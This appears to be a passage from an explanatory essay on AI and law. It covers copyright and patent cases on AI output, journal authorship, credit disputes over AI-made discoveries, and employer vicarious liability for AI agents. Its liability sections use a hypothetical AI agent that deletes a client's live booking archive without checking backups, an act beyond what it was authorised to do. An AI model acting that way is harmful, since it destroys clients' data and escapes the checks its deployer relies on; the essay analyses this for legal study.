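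Allen replies that the Office holds AI users to a standard it has never applied to photographers. A photographer can own a picture even if luck decided what the camera caught. The comparison has some force, because copyright has never required control over every detail. But a photographer usually chooses the position, the moment and the framing, and those choices directly determine what the picture shows. Allen's prompts left the corresponding choices to Midjourney, although after hundreds of rounds of revision it is harder to say that he made none of them.

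The court may not answer that question in full. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to federal agencies' decisions, so the judge is reviewing whether the Office acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. According to IP & Media Law Updates, a win for him might only require the Office to examine the facts more closely. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May 2026, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

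A newer case may test the Office's position harder. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software redo the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and he sued in California in May 2026. Because Sahni started with his own photograph, it is unclear exactly what the Office could ask him to disclaim.

### Who owns the city guide?

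In the Copyright Office's view, the marketing employee who requested the city guide contributed only an idea. Nobody edited the result, so there was no human authorship. There is therefore no copyright for the company to own under the work-made-for-hire rule, and a competitor could copy the guide without infringing any copyright of the company's. Even if Allen won, the company would probably not benefit much, because the employee made one request and Allen made hundreds.

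The answer changes if staff do more. Suppose the agent drafts forty entries, and the copywriter picks twelve, arranges them as a two-day walk and writes a new introduction. The company owns the introduction as a work made for hire, and could also own the selection and arrangement if they are creative enough. In both cases, the hired creator is the copywriter who used the agent. But copyright would not stop a competitor from copying one of the agent's unedited restaurant descriptions.

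This makes ownership depend on the work that firms buy agents to avoid. A person working with an image generator may study and revise hundreds of results, whereas an agent can also plan the guide, choose what goes into it and put it on the website. The company can own less of the guide as it delegates more of those choices.

Contracts do not solve the problem, because a vendor can assign only rights that exist, even if its terms assign all rights in the output to the travel company. The law firm KJK's *Who Owns AI-Generated Work?* (2026) says that the standard assignment clauses companies have long used with employees and suppliers transfer nothing where people contributed no meaningful authorship. A contract can still restrict what the vendor does with the guide, but it cannot bind a competitor who never signed it.

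The company can still face a lawsuit over the guide. If one of the illustrations closely copies a photographer's picture, the company has reproduced and distributed that picture by publishing it. The photographer would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended to copy, or that the company owns the guide.

A freelance artist sued Hachette Book Group, alleging that it had used AI to make book covers derived from his artwork. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, a New York judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. A closer copy could have led to a different result.

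A firm that did copy might argue fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying, but that defence can take time to resolve. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the judge in the film company Alcon Entertainment's suit against Tesla decided that fair use most likely could not be properly assessed until at least summary judgment, when a court can decide a case on the evidence without a trial. The travel company could spend that long defending a guide in which it holds no copyright. A competitor that copied the guide would owe the company nothing under copyright law, although the photographer could sue the competitor too.

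## Being named as the maker, apart from owning the work

Credit, the public naming of a maker, often goes to someone other than the owner. American newspapers print their reporters' names even though staff writers have no legal claim to a byline. Readers want to know who wrote the story, and a reporter looking for another job needs proof of having written it. For inventions, the law requires the maker to be named.

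### Inventors keep their names and sometimes get extra pay

An American patent has to name the people who came up with the invention, even when their employer owns it. The employer never becomes the inventor, although copyright law does make it the author of a staff writer's article. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court confirmed that an invention belongs first to its inventor, which is why companies have their engineers sign assignments. A company can apply for the patent itself, but it must still name the inventors, and an uncorrected error in the list can invalidate the patent.

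In Britain, most inventions that employees make as part of their normal duties belong to the employer from the start. The inventor still has a right to be named in the patent, a right that employees don't have for what they write at work.

British law also lets an employee claim a fair share of the money from an invention if the patent brings the employer an "outstanding benefit". Ian Shanks joined a Unilever company in 1982 on a salary of £18,000 and built the first version of a device for measuring glucose. Unilever owned the patents and made about £24 million from them. The patent tribunal and the lower courts rejected Shanks's claim, partly because £24 million was small compared with Unilever's other profits. In *Shanks v Unilever* (2019), the UK Supreme Court rejected the idea that a company could be too big to pay. It awarded him £2 million, which was 5% of the benefit plus an allowance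 for the years he had waited.

Under Germany's Employee Inventions Act of 1957, an employer that claims an employee's invention owes reasonable pay for it, even if the invention's benefit isn't outstanding. The amount depends on the invention's commercial value, the employee's position and how much the company contributed.

A firm whose AI agent makes an invention alone has no employee to pay for it. If an employee and an agent make the invention together, a German employer could argue that the agent is part of the company's contribution, like its laboratory, and that the employee should be paid less.

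### Why an AI system cannot be the inventor

Before the copyright ruling against him, Stephen Thaler had sought the same recognition for a machine in patent law. He applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases ruled against Thaler. The law firm Goodwin notes in *DC Circuit Holds That AI Cannot Be an Author Under Copyright Law* that the result parallels the one in copyright. The reasoning was easier, though, because the patent statute calls the inventor an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. In the copyright case, Judge Millett had to infer from many parts of the statute that an author must be human.

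The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. As a fallback, Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that this principle covers physical property, not ideas. Under British law, only the inventor, or someone whose right comes through the inventor, can get a patent. A machine's owner has the same problem as the travel company with its city guide, because the owner's right depends on a human maker and there isn't one.

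Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor in 2024, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. Readers of the patent can therefore learn of the machine's role even though the named inventor is a person.

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on inventions made with AI. It had previously asked whether a person contributed significantly to each claimed invention, a test courts use for joint inventors. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind. If several people worked on the invention, the Office applies the joint-inventor test only to them. The applicant must name people as inventors, and someone who only asked an agent for a solution and recognised a good one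 might not qualify.

Thaler's applications failed because he insisted that no human had invented anything. The Office normally presumes that the people named are the true inventors, so a less candid applicant could have named himself, probably without objection. The rule therefore rewards people for claiming a machine's idea as their own. The risk is that a competitor who later challenges the patent can demand the agent's logs.

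### Journals want authors who can answer for the work

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Accountability includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about the paper's accuracy or integrity.

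Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a few papers listed it as a co-author. *Nurse Education in Practice* published one, then issued a correction removing the chatbot. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added to its recommendations that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It asks human authors to disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with analysis in the methods section. *Nature* and *Science* also refuse AI authors.

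An agent that searches the data and drafts the paper could arguably meet the first two conditions. It does not meet the accountability condition, so the rule is justified only if credit requires someone who can answer for the work.

One argument against naming an AI agent as an author is that a byline tells readers who is responsible for the paper. A reader who finds an error needs somebody to write to, and a university that suspects fraud needs somebody to question. Authors who know they will be held responsible have a reason to check their work, because a retraction would damage their reputation. An AI agent has no such reason, and if it were named in the byline, the people who ran it could blame it for mistakes they should have caught.

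But journals don't hold every human author to this standard. They print the names of researchers who died before publication. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 physicists, and few of them could have defended every step. Readers of these papers can still find a living author to question. That supports requiring every paper to have some people who answer for it, which is a weaker rule than requiring everyone named to be able to answer for it.

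Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that only someone with competence and understanding can make a discovery. In their account, a discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, whatever abilities the discoverer has. If they are right, a history of science that leaves out an AI discoverer is inaccurate. This doesn't settle who belongs in a byline, because authors also vouch for the paper.

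Human authors can still disclose what a machine did, though the stronger complaint about the journals' rule is that a human byline can hide it. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) describes a paper on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The paper's human authors chose to credit OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with first conjecturing the central formula. A note that they "used AI tools" could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it supplied the main idea.

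Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, doubt that authors can always separate their own contributions from an AI agent's. For example, a user might ask an agent for a report on the costs of limiting climate change, and the agent might shift the focus to the ethics of adapting to it. The user reacts, the agent adjusts, and after enough rounds nobody can tell which ideas came from whom. They conclude that, for practical reasons, the law may have to treat human and machine contributions alike. That may suit a long exchange between one person and a chatbot, but an agent working alone for hours can leave a detailed record of its steps. The record makes the agent's part easier to identify, provided that the firm keeps it and lets others see it.

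### The Yang–Mills proof

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed whether the proof was correct and whether its attribution was fair. A computer had checked the proof's logic, but the theorem OpenAI offered was at first slightly too weak to support the company's announcement. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

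Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Their statement of 25 November does not name the people whose work OpenAI failed to credit properly. A proof checker can't detect this omission, because a proof is just as valid without its citations.

The committee's wording does not consistently name one maker. Its statements are titled "Proof by OpenAI", while Douglas and colleagues wrote in early November of an "LLM produced result", meaning one made by a large language model. The model may have written the proof, but OpenAI chose to submit it to the committee and could first have had people check what it drew from earlier research.

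### The enzyme and the Copenhagen team

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, compares the system to CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing, and attributes the find to Claude working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, credits the agents in its title but lists six people as its authors, Yoon, Athukoralage and four colleagues, all at Anthropic. They write that session transcripts show Claude noticing the enzyme family because of its unusual DNA repeats.

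The division of labour was less clear than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's documents. About 950 agents ran the initial search for some 21 hours without human intervention. The authors then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

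Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the find matched his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

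Hunt (2026) reported in the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called the two results essentially the same finding. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search further than Anthropic suggested. No public evidence settles the question. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, said that many researchers already knew about such systems, so an independent rediscovery is plausible.

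Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, and Anthropic could not cite work it had never seen. But if Claude had learned of the repeats from Mestre's chats, his team would deserve credit even though it had published nothing. One could ask a human researcher where the idea came from and check notebooks and emails, but the evidence about Claude is in Anthropic's training records, which Mestre can't inspect.

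A dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raised the same worry earlier that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, asked whether his private sessions with OpenAI's Codex had influenced the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) framed the issue as whether researchers can safely use AI labs' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI denied any influence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company later credited both men with concurrent work and offered to recognise their priority.

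Commercial rivalry complicated the matter. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarises Buckmaster's account, in which OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck proposed that Buckmaster write up the result as sole author, leaving out Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster attributed much of his own success to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Smithsonian Magazine reported, so more people had a claim to credit than either company's announcement implied.

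### Who should be named?

People who only typed a request have a weak claim to be named as makers. The people at Anthropic who set the task also directed the later analysis, ran the experiments and put their names to the report. That justifies their place in the byline, but not credit for noticing the repeats first.

An account of how the work was done should name the model and describe its part. Calling the agent the discoverer invites a less useful argument. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, notes that once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, the only answers are breakthrough or bust. Some biologists said that spotting an odd pattern is the easy part and that discovery means finding out what the system does, which Anthropic had not yet done. But the agents had narrowed 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying,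 and a plain description would have given them credit for that real scientific work.

The developer should be named too, partly because it paid for the computing but also because only it can look up what went into the model and answer a complaint like Mestre's. When another company deploys the agent, that company's staff can vouch for the result but usually can't trace where the idea came from, so a byline that lists only them leaves out the developer, which has the evidence.

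Earlier researchers should get credit when their work can be identified. Nobody can cite every text used to train a model, but a firm can have specialists search for closely related earlier work before it announces a discovery, and correct the record if such work turns up later.

Understanding may count for more as machines produce more of the results. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including Navier–Stokes, although OpenAI has said it will not claim the money. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute acknowledges that its rules, which also cover how to assign credit, date from a time when computer proof-checking was much weaker. It still stands by the principles behind them, which are correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. People who explain a machine's proof well enough for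 others to accept it could have a claim to some of the credit, even though they did not find it.

The travel company's city guide needs much less. The company could state in a line that an AI agent wrote the text and that the company publishes it, so readers know whom to contact about a closed museum. The marketing employee shouldn't sign the guide without checking it. If the agent took its walking route from a local resident's blog, the company should name the resident, even if copyright law would let it use the route without asking.

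## How an employer comes to answer for an employee's wrong

An employee who carelessly hurts someone at work is liable, and the employer becomes liable too. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, by contrast, the employer replaces the employee as the author.

Lawyers call the employer's liability vicarious, meaning that it arises from someone else's wrong and requires no fault by the employer. An employer who did everything possible to prevent an accident may still have to pay. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania quoted the state's highest court, which described vicarious liability as "a policy-based allocation of risk".

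Vicarious liability differs from ordinary negligence, where a defendant pays for its own carelessness. A casebook on H2O, an online library of open legal textbooks, gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver it knows drives blindfolded. The shop is liable for every car he hits because hiring him was careless. Under vicarious liability, the shop can be liable without having been careless. Even if it hires a driver with a spotless record and trains him well, it still has to pay when he runs a red light on a delivery and hits a car.

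### The three elements

The usual form of vicarious liability for employers is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Restatement (Third) of Agency, as quoted in another casebook on H2O, applies it when an employee "commits a tort while acting within the scope of employment". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can award compensation. The victim therefore has to prove an employment relationship, a tort by the employee and a link between the tort and the job.

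The employment requirement excludes most independent contractors. If the sculptor James Earl Reid had dropped a statue on a passer-by, the charity that commissioned it would probably not have been liable. Courts make exceptions for duties they consider too important to delegate. In *Wiggs v. City of Phoenix* (2000), a car killed a young woman crossing a street at dusk, where a streetlight may have been out. The city had hired a power company to maintain its streetlights. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the city would have to answer for any negligence by the power company as if the company were its employee, because keeping the streets safe was the city's own duty.

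The second element is a wrong by the employee, because the employer's liability derives from the employee's. If a delivery driver drives carefully and a cyclist swerves into the van, the driver owes nothing, and neither does the delivery company unless it is itself careless. Whether an AI agent can commit such a wrong is disputed.

Even when every worker is human, it can be hard to say who did wrong. A family sued the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania over a birth in 2018, arguing that the staff should have decided on a caesarean earlier. The jury awarded $182.7 million without finding any particular doctor or nurse at fault. An appeals court upheld the award, partly because the hospital had agreed that the staff were its agents and had described them as a team. The law firm Duane Morris reports in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability and Increased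 Risk* (2026) that the state's highest court agreed in July 2026 to decide whether a jury must find a specific person at fault before the employer has to pay. A ruling for the hospital would make it harder to sue any organisation whose mistakes result from many people's work.

The third element limits an employer's liability to wrongs connected with the employee's work. A driver's collision on a delivery round meets this element, but one in the driver's own car on a day off usually does not. Courts apply several tests to the cases in between.

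### The employee still owes the money

Respondeat superior does not excuse the employee. If a delivery driver injures someone, the victim can sue the driver, the company or both, but cannot collect the same loss twice. Victims mostly pursue the company because it has more money, and H2O's casebook adds that a jury may feel sorry for a worker.

An employer that did nothing wrong itself can, in principle, recover from the employee what it paid for the employee's wrong. Lawyers call this indemnity, and it makes the employer closer to a guarantor than to a wrongdoer. The Arizona Supreme Court distinguished indemnity from contribution, which lets an employer that was partly at fault recover only the other party's share.

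In practice, employers seldom ask employees to repay the damages. The best-known exception is a British case, *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957). A lorry driver named Martin Lister backed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurers paid the father, then sued Martin in the company's name. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three to two that the son had to repay the money. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

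American employers have similar reasons not to sue their employees. Few workers could repay a serious injury award, and a firm that sues its drivers will have trouble hiring more. Standard business liability policies also tend to cover employees, and an insurer generally cannot sue someone it covers over the insured loss. California's labour code goes further and makes employers cover necessary losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. So employees are legally liable but usually pay little, and most of the pressure on them to be careful comes from the threat of dismissal.

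### How shares of fault combine

Courts often have to divide a loss among several people. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable sum from any one of them. Under several liability, each pays only in proportion to the fault the jury assigned them. Many American states have moved towards several liability, which created a puzzle about employers, because a blameless employer's percentage of fault is zero.

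The city of Phoenix made this kind of argument when it said it could no longer be liable for its contractor's negligence because Arizona had largely abolished joint liability. But the statute, headed *Joint and several liability abolished*, kept a party responsible for the fault of its "agent or servant". The Arizona Supreme Court reasoned that an employer whose liability is purely vicarious has no fault of its own to allocate, because the law holds it responsible for someone else's. If a jury did assign percentages to both the employer and the person it answers for, the judge would add them and enter judgment against the employer for the total.

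The American Law Institute adopted the same approach in section 13 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the section as making an employer in this position "liable for the entire share of comparative responsibility assigned to the other". If a jury finds a delivery driver 30% at fault for a crash and another motorist 70%, the delivery company owes the driver's 30%, whether the state's general rule is joint or several liability. It doesn't owe a further 30% of its own.

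Other states reach similar results by counting employer and employee as one party. Nguyen and colleagues cite Georgia, which treats the two as a single wrongdoer, and a similar conclusion in Florida. Section 876 of California's Code of Civil Procedure divides a judgment equally among the wrongdoers who owe it, but an employer liable only for its employee's tort shares one portion with the employee. If the driver, the delivery company and the other motorist all owed a judgment in California, the motorist would contribute half rather than a third.

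The addition can have a large effect, as in *Spencer v. Johnson*. The Philadelphia Joint Board, a small labour union, gave its employee Tina Johnson a car because she might have to drive to a worksite at any hour. In October 2014 her husband Cleveland, who had been drinking and whose licence was suspended, took the car to move it to a better parking space and hit Keith Spencer, a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Spencer now needs a wheelchair and constant care.

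The jury found all three defendants negligent and set the damages at about $12.98 million. It assigned 36% of the liability to Cleveland, 19% to Tina and 45% to the union. Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act normally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage, but a defendant assigned at least 60% can owe the full amount. The trial judge therefore limited the union's liability to 45% of the damages, about $5.84 million before interest.

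The Superior Court of Pennsylvania reversed that decision. It treated Tina's negligence as the union's and added her 19% to the union's 45%, for a total of 64%. On its own, adding her share would have raised the union's liability to about $8.3 million. But because the total exceeded the 60% threshold, the union was liable for the full $12.98 million, including the part assigned to Cleveland, who had never worked for the union. Tina remained liable as well.

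The case is better authority for adding the shares than for the finding that Tina was at work. She had driven to a family gathering, and the verdict form had no question about whether she was acting for the union. The appeals judges thought the jury could have concluded that she was, since she was on call day and night. They resolved the doubt in Spencer's favour because the union could have asked for a clearer form.

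The court also gave a second reason, that the Fair Share Act applies only when the victim's own negligence is an issue. The law firm Eckert Seamans, in *The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's Interpretation of The Fair Share Act* (2021), considered that part unnecessary to the result and so arguably not binding. The court refused a rehearing in May, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), which had urged one. A federal judge has since predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would agree with the second reason, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Federal District Court Comments on Fair Share Act's Applicability*. If it does, an employer could owe a blameless pedestrian full damages even when its combined share is far below 60%.

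### Why make a blameless employer pay?

One reason to hold employers liable is that they choose, train and schedule their workers and can dismiss them, so they can prevent accidents that outsiders cannot. Taken alone, this argument seems to justify liability only for bad supervision. But victims will often struggle to prove bad supervision, because the records and witnesses are inside the firm. In Spencer's case, a union manager testified that the union had no formal way of finding out who was driving its cars. If victims had to prove what the employer knew, employers would have a reason not to check.

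A second argument for holding employers liable rests on the risks that a business creates. A firm that sends vans into traffic all day will cause some collisions, however good its drivers are, and it takes the profits from the deliveries. *Bussard v. Minimed* (2003), a California case reproduced in H2O's *Liability and Responsibility*, is an example. Minimed had its building sprayed with pesticide overnight. An employee fell ill at work the next day, set off for home and ran into the back of Barbara Bussard's car. A commute normally falls outside an employee's work, but the court held that this one did not, because the job had made the driver unfit to drive.

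Employers can also spread a loss. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost to the public in its prices. He was writing about defective products, but the argument also fits employers. A travel company that sells 50,000 trips a year could recover a $100,000 loss by adding $2 to the price of each. The ability to spread losses isn't enough to justify making the employer pay, because a wealthy bystander can spread losses too. The link between the wrong and the employee's job explains why this particular company should do it.

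The most practical argument for vicarious liability is that employees often cannot pay. Without it, a cyclist with a lifelong injury might win a judgment against a driver who has only a few thousand dollars in savings. Pennsylvania's definition expressly allows the victim to turn to the employer even if the worker has disappeared or has no money.

The main objection to employer liability is that it makes people pay without being at fault. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1891 that making one person pay for another's wrong goes against common sense. A firm that trained its drivers well can owe as much for the same kind of collision as one that barely trained them. It is also unclear why a shopkeeper who may have little more money than their only employee should be held to the same rule as a national delivery company.

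Part of the answer is that the law can make an employer pay without blaming it. The Arizona court called such employers "fault free" in the same passage where it confirmed that they must pay. Many states allow punitive damages only when managers took part in the wrong, approved it or were reckless in hiring the worker. The law can therefore treat careful and careless firms differently, but it does so mostly after the victim has been compensated. The objection still has some force for the smallest employers, although they can buy insurance and an injured stranger usually can't plan for the accident.

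### What an $800 check is worth

Vicarious liability also affects how many accidents happen. Suppose a human clerk tidies the travel company's storage, and deleting a client's booking archive by mistake would cost the client $100,000. If the clerk starts without checking the backups, the probability of that mistake is 2%. Checking every folder against the backups first costs $800 and cuts it to 0.5%.

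The expected harm is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which is $2,000 without the check and $500 with it. Spending $800 on the check therefore saves $1,500, a net gain of $700, so anyone who counted the client's losses as their own would pay for it.

Now suppose the clerk would have to pay for both the check and any harm, and has $10,000. A court can take no more than that, so the clerk's expected payment falls only from $200 to $50. The check saves the clerk $150 and costs $800, so a clerk who cares only about money skips it. The same calculation for other payers gives these results:

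| Who pays for the harm | Most a court can collect | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with the check | Saving | Worth $800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | $10,000 | $200 | $50 | $150 | No |
| A nearly empty company | $30,000 | $600 | $150 | $450 | No |
| The travel company | $100,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 | Yes |
| An AI agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

A payer needs about $53,000 before the check is worthwhile, since 1.5% of that sum is $800. If people had to pay only when they had skipped the check, doing it would save the clerk $200 and the travel company $2,000, so neither would change its decision.

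A liable travel company will therefore require the check. It can pay the clerk for the time, put the step in writing and look at the logs occasionally. It can also threaten to fire the clerk, who may value the job far more than the $10,000 in savings that a court could take. An employer that faced no liability would have an incentive to skip the check, because it takes up paid working time and the losses fall on the client.

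Courts could achieve some of this by holding the company liable only for its own carelessness. A judge can see that the company had no rule about backups, but will find it much harder to work out afterwards whether the clerk had too many tasks that week or whether the manager discouraged questions. Vicarious liability makes the company pay for the clerk's mistakes and lets it decide which of these problems to fix.

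The table also shows the rule's limits. A company with only $30,000 skips the check, as the clerk does, so making the employer pay helps only if the employer has money or insurance. Insurance helps victims, but it weakens the employer's incentive to be careful unless the insurer asks about backups before setting the premium.

The last row is the AI agent, which cannot own money and has no career that a dismissal would damage. Kolt analyzes the problem using the economics of delegation, which studies what happens when one party acts for another while knowing more and having room to choose. The conventional remedies are designing incentives, monitoring and enforcing rules. He argues that these may not work on agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

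An agent may still be careful. It may make the check for a few cents' worth of computing, and it has no reason to skip it to leave work early. But whether it makes the check depends on how the developer trained it and on what the deploying firm told it to do and allowed it to access. Any financial incentive has to fall on those companies or on the people who work for them. The firm also loses a safeguard it had with the clerk, who might have looked at the backups unprompted for fear of losing the job.

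## Liability when the doer cannot itself commit a wrong

If a human clerk carelessly deletes a client's booking archive, the travel company has to pay because the clerk committed a wrong at work. If the company's AI agent makes the same mistake, some lawyers would say that the company owes nothing on that basis, however careless the deletion looks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A firm is vicariously liable only for a wrong that the doer committed.
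2. Only a legal person can commit a wrong, because only a legal person owes duties.
3. An AI agent is not a legal person.
4. So the agent commits no wrong, and no liability passes to the firm.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, accepts this argument. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in final form in summer 2026, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and that an AI tool is not a legal person. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm expects them to find it persuasive.

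Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, compares the victim to someone hurt by a natural event. If no human was careless, the victim has nobody to sue.

The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where no copyright passed to the machine's owner because the work had no human author. The lack of a human hurts the travel company in copyright, because competitors can copy its guide, but helps it in tort, because the client bears the loss. A company that replaced all its clerks with agents would lose some copyrights and avoid some liabilities, and many companies would gladly accept that exchange.

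### Treating the agent's act as the firm's own

English judges once disagreed about whether an employer's liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong. Under the "servant's tort" theory, the employer is liable for the employee's breach of duty. Under the "master's tort" theory, a judge treats the employee's act as the employer's own and then asks whether the employer breached a duty by doing it. The two theories lead to the same result in most cases, but they differ when the victim cannot hold the employee liable for the act.

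In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband's carelessness at work injured his wife, who had the same employer. English law did not then let spouses sue each other for such wrongs, but the Court of Appeal allowed her to recover from the employer. Lord Justice Denning explained that an employer's liability is its own, for failing to see that its staff work carefully.

The House of Lords rejected Denning's theory three years later, and the UK Supreme Court still describes vicarious liability as liability for a tort that someone else committed. The result in *Broom* can be explained without Denning's theory. The husband breached a duty of care he owed his wife, and the law only stopped her from suing him, whereas an AI agent owes no duty it could breach.

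Some Australian judges continued to favour the master's tort theory, but the High Court made it harder to use in *Bird v DP* (2024). A man sued a Catholic diocese because a priest had abused him as a child, and the court refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employees. An AI agent, like the priest, is not an employee. The majority did recognise a separate kind of liability, under which an act counts as the principal's own if the principal authorised it. This does not require the doer to have committed a wrong, so it looks more promising for AI. But the travel company authorised the agent to tidy its storage, not to destroy a live archive.

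American judges have also attributed software's output to a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, cited in Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a federal appeals court treated the recommendations of TikTok's algorithm as the platform's own expressive conduct, without asking whether the algorithm had done anything wrong. The case concerned a federal immunity for online platforms, so it is weak authority on vicarious liability.

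A court taking the same approach to the archive would ask whether the travel company would have been careless if it had deleted the files itself. Deleting a live archive without checking the backups would almost certainly be careless, so the company would owe the client $100,000. It would owe nothing if the deletion was reasonable, for example because the client had mistakenly marked the folder as obsolete.

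### Judging conduct without a mind

The premise that only a legal person can commit a wrong combines the idea that wrongdoing requires a mind with the idea that it requires someone who owes a duty.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that liability should not require a mind. Judges cannot see people's thoughts, and companies have none, so the law has two ways to assign liability without relying on them. It can presume that an actor intended the consequences of an act, or compare the act with an outside standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI programs.

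Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes does consider a defendant's state of mind. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judges adopted this rule because people who feared lawsuits might stop contributing to public debate. An AI program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply the rule to its operators. In their view, people generally should not get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

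Under that principle, deleting the archive was careless, since a reasonable clerk would have checked, but the principle alone does not make the company liable. Ayres and Balkin agree that the responsible actors are the program's users, not the program. A judge would therefore need a rule that makes the company liable for careless conduct by something that owed the client no duty.

Huberman proposes such a rule. He would recognise autonomous machines as a new legal category, "pure legal agents", whose conduct could be tortious even though they have no legal personality. The human or company that deployed a machine would be liable for tortious harm the machine caused in the course of deployment, much as an employer is liable for an employee's torts. This answers the argument directly, but judges would have to invent a category, and the UK taskforce expects existing law to be adequate without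 one.

Holding a firm liable for the acts of an AI agent would have a precedent of sorts in Roman law, which denied legal personhood to slaves. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how creditors could nevertheless sue a master over a slave's business dealings. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the deal, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had let the slave manage. When a slave committed a wrong, the master had to pay the victim or hand the slave over. The precedent is grim, and also imperfect, because slaves were human beings who could be at fault in the ordinary sense. But it shows that lawmakers can make someone liable for the acts of another whom they refuse to recognise as a person.

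Gervais and Nay think existing doctrine is enough. They call AI systems phantom agents because the systems affect people's legal rights but cannot bear responsibility. In their account, legal personhood and attribution of conduct are separate questions, so a court can attribute an agent's acts to a company without giving the agent any rights. A court can also treat the same conduct as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal trial.

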